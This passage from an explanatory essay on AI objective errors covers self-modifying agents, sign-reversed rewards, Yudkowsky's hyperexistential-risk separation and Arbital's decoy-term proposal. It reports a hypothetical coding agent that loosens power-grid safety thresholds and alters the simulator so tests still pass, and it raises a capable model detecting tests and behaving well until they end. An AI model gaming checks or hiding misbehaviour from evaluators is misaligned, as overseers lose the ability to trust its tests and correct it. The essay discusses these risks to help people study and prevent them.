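Marklund and colleagues give a more ordinary example of interference. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Engineers could fix this fault after seeing it, but they couldn't list every such fault beforehand, and the first sign of this one might be a catastrophic blackout.

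Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered Grace point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They contend that existing work already addresses some of the objections, and that the others disappear if the argument for AI x-risk is put slightly differently. They thought the alignment techniques of the time were probably not enough to prevent a catastrophe. Neither side has a measurement of how close to correct an objective has to be, which Grace regards as the real question.

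### Errors in an agent that can change itself

An agent that rewrites its own program might turn a small error into a large one. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that whether this happens depends on where the error is. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. Earlier work had proved that this ability does not harm a perfectly rational agent.

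Tětek and colleagues first consider an agent with a correct objective whose choices can fall short of the best return by up to ε. The agent discounts the future, so a loss of L at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹L at the start. It may therefore modify itself in a way that looks almost harmless now but causes a large loss later. The possible loss at step t is ε/γᵗ⁻¹, which grows until it reaches the entire available return, or 1/(1 − γ) if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.

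They compare this with an agent that chooses perfectly but whose reward function is wrong by up to ε. Its possible loss is 2ε/(1 − γ) at every step. The table uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, so the most an agent can lose is 100.

| Step | Possible loss from imperfect choices | Possible loss from a wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 918 | 100 | 2 |

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9, imperfect choices can cost the agent everything by step 67.

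The wrong reward does no additional harm over time because the agent still accurately judges every change to itself by that reward, so it has no reason to adopt a policy that scores worse on it. The same is true of small errors in its beliefs about the world. In this model, self-modification doesn't make a nearly correct objective more dangerous, although a real agent would also make imperfect choices.

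These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every agent would do so badly. They assume the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody corrects it. They also assume the reward is nearly right in every possible situation, which excludes a large missing term or a spike like the one in the railway example.

### The fully reversed objective

According to the fragility argument, the result is a future with nothing of value in it, but a reversed sign could lead to something worse. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the term "hyperexistential" for any outcome worse than an agent quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

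Suppose an agent maximises V, a complete and accurate description of human values. A sign error would make it maximise −V and seek out whatever people would hate most. The same error in a paperclip maximiser would not have this effect, because the resulting agent would prevent paperclips. The more accurately an objective describes human values, the worse its reversal can be, as the GPT-2 incident showed on a small scale. Marklund and colleagues likewise expect that maximising the exact opposite of people's wishes would typically be much worse than maximising an arbitrary objective.

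Yudkowsky proposes keeping an agent's design far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than extinction. Engineers usually just try to prevent errors, even when a working design is very close to a faulty one. For example, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34. Yudkowsky accepts that preventing errors may be the best anyone can do about extinction, because any agent powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Far fewer possible outcomes are worse than extinction, so he thinks designers can stay away from those altogether.

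### A decoy for a reversed agent

One idea is to add a decoy term, W, that gives the lowest possible score to something pointless. Arbital, the website that published Yudkowsky's proposal, uses the example of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the whole objective V + W is reversed, the agent covers the universe with these pieces of paper instead of creating what people fear most. The table gives invented scores for each use of a unit of matter.

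| Use | V | W | V + W | Reversed: −(V + W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decoy paper | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

The penalty has to apply to every piece of paper. If it applied only once, the reversed agent would make a single piece and use the rest of the universe's matter to produce suffering. The decoy also fails if a bug reverses V before the program adds W, because the objective becomes −V + W, and the agent then avoids the decoy and produces suffering.

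Arbital rejects the idea for another reason: a working agent would remove the decoy. Suppose the agent is building a successor that has a one-in-a-million chance of being reversed. Under V + W, keeping W loses an expected 0.01 points per unit of matter, because a reversed successor would make decoy paper. Dropping W loses only 0.001, because a reversed successor would then cause suffering, which is scored as ten times less bad. The agent therefore leaves W out of its successor, which removes the protection.

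A possible repair is to choose a decoy event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once if nothing prevented it. The event would then still happen if the agent left W out of its successor, so the agent would have a reason to keep W, which makes the successor try to prevent the event. But W has to be small enough that the working agent doesn't neglect V to prevent the event, and large enough that a reversed agent prefers causing the event to causing suffering.

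Arbital's preferred solution is to avoid describing the worst outcomes at all. An early agent would do limited tasks and avoid any side effects that its operators hadn't approved. If it learned from labelled examples, people would give death and everything worse than death the same label. Suffering would then score 0 in the table, the same as paperclips, so a reversed agent would have no reason to prefer it.

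One reader objected that a correctly working agent would also be indifferent if it had to choose between human extinction and something worse. Another reader doubted that an agent could learn what people value without also learning what they hate. To find out how much someone values being free of pain, for example, the agent has to compare it with being in pain.

### Whether such a bug would survive testing

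A reversed reward is most likely to be noticed when an agent learns everything from that reward. The agent starts out incompetent, so it would behave badly long before it could hide this or resist being switched off. It would often fail to learn anything useful. A truly terrible outcome also requires everything else to work, including an accurate description of human values and effective optimisation. If the description is poor, its opposite is probably another arbitrary objective, which might still be deadly but would not aim at suffering.

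This is less reassuring for language models, because developers train them on huge amounts of text before applying any reward. GPT-2 could already write fluently before OpenAI trained it on the reversed reward. A much more capable model might detect that it was being tested and behave well until the test ended. OpenAI noticed the GPT-2 bug only after training, even though that model could not hide it.

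Testing can't catch a reversal of the objective that happens afterwards, for instance through a faulty update or a memory error. An agent that uses the objective to score its options at every decision would change its behaviour at once, while a trained language model would change only if someone trained it again.

Before training, developers can check the sign with little effort by running a few outcomes that clearly differ in quality, such as a happy story and an offensive one, through the complete scoring code and seeing which gets the higher final score. This would probably have exposed the GPT-2 bug within minutes, but it would miss a reversed term that affects only outcomes nobody thought to include.
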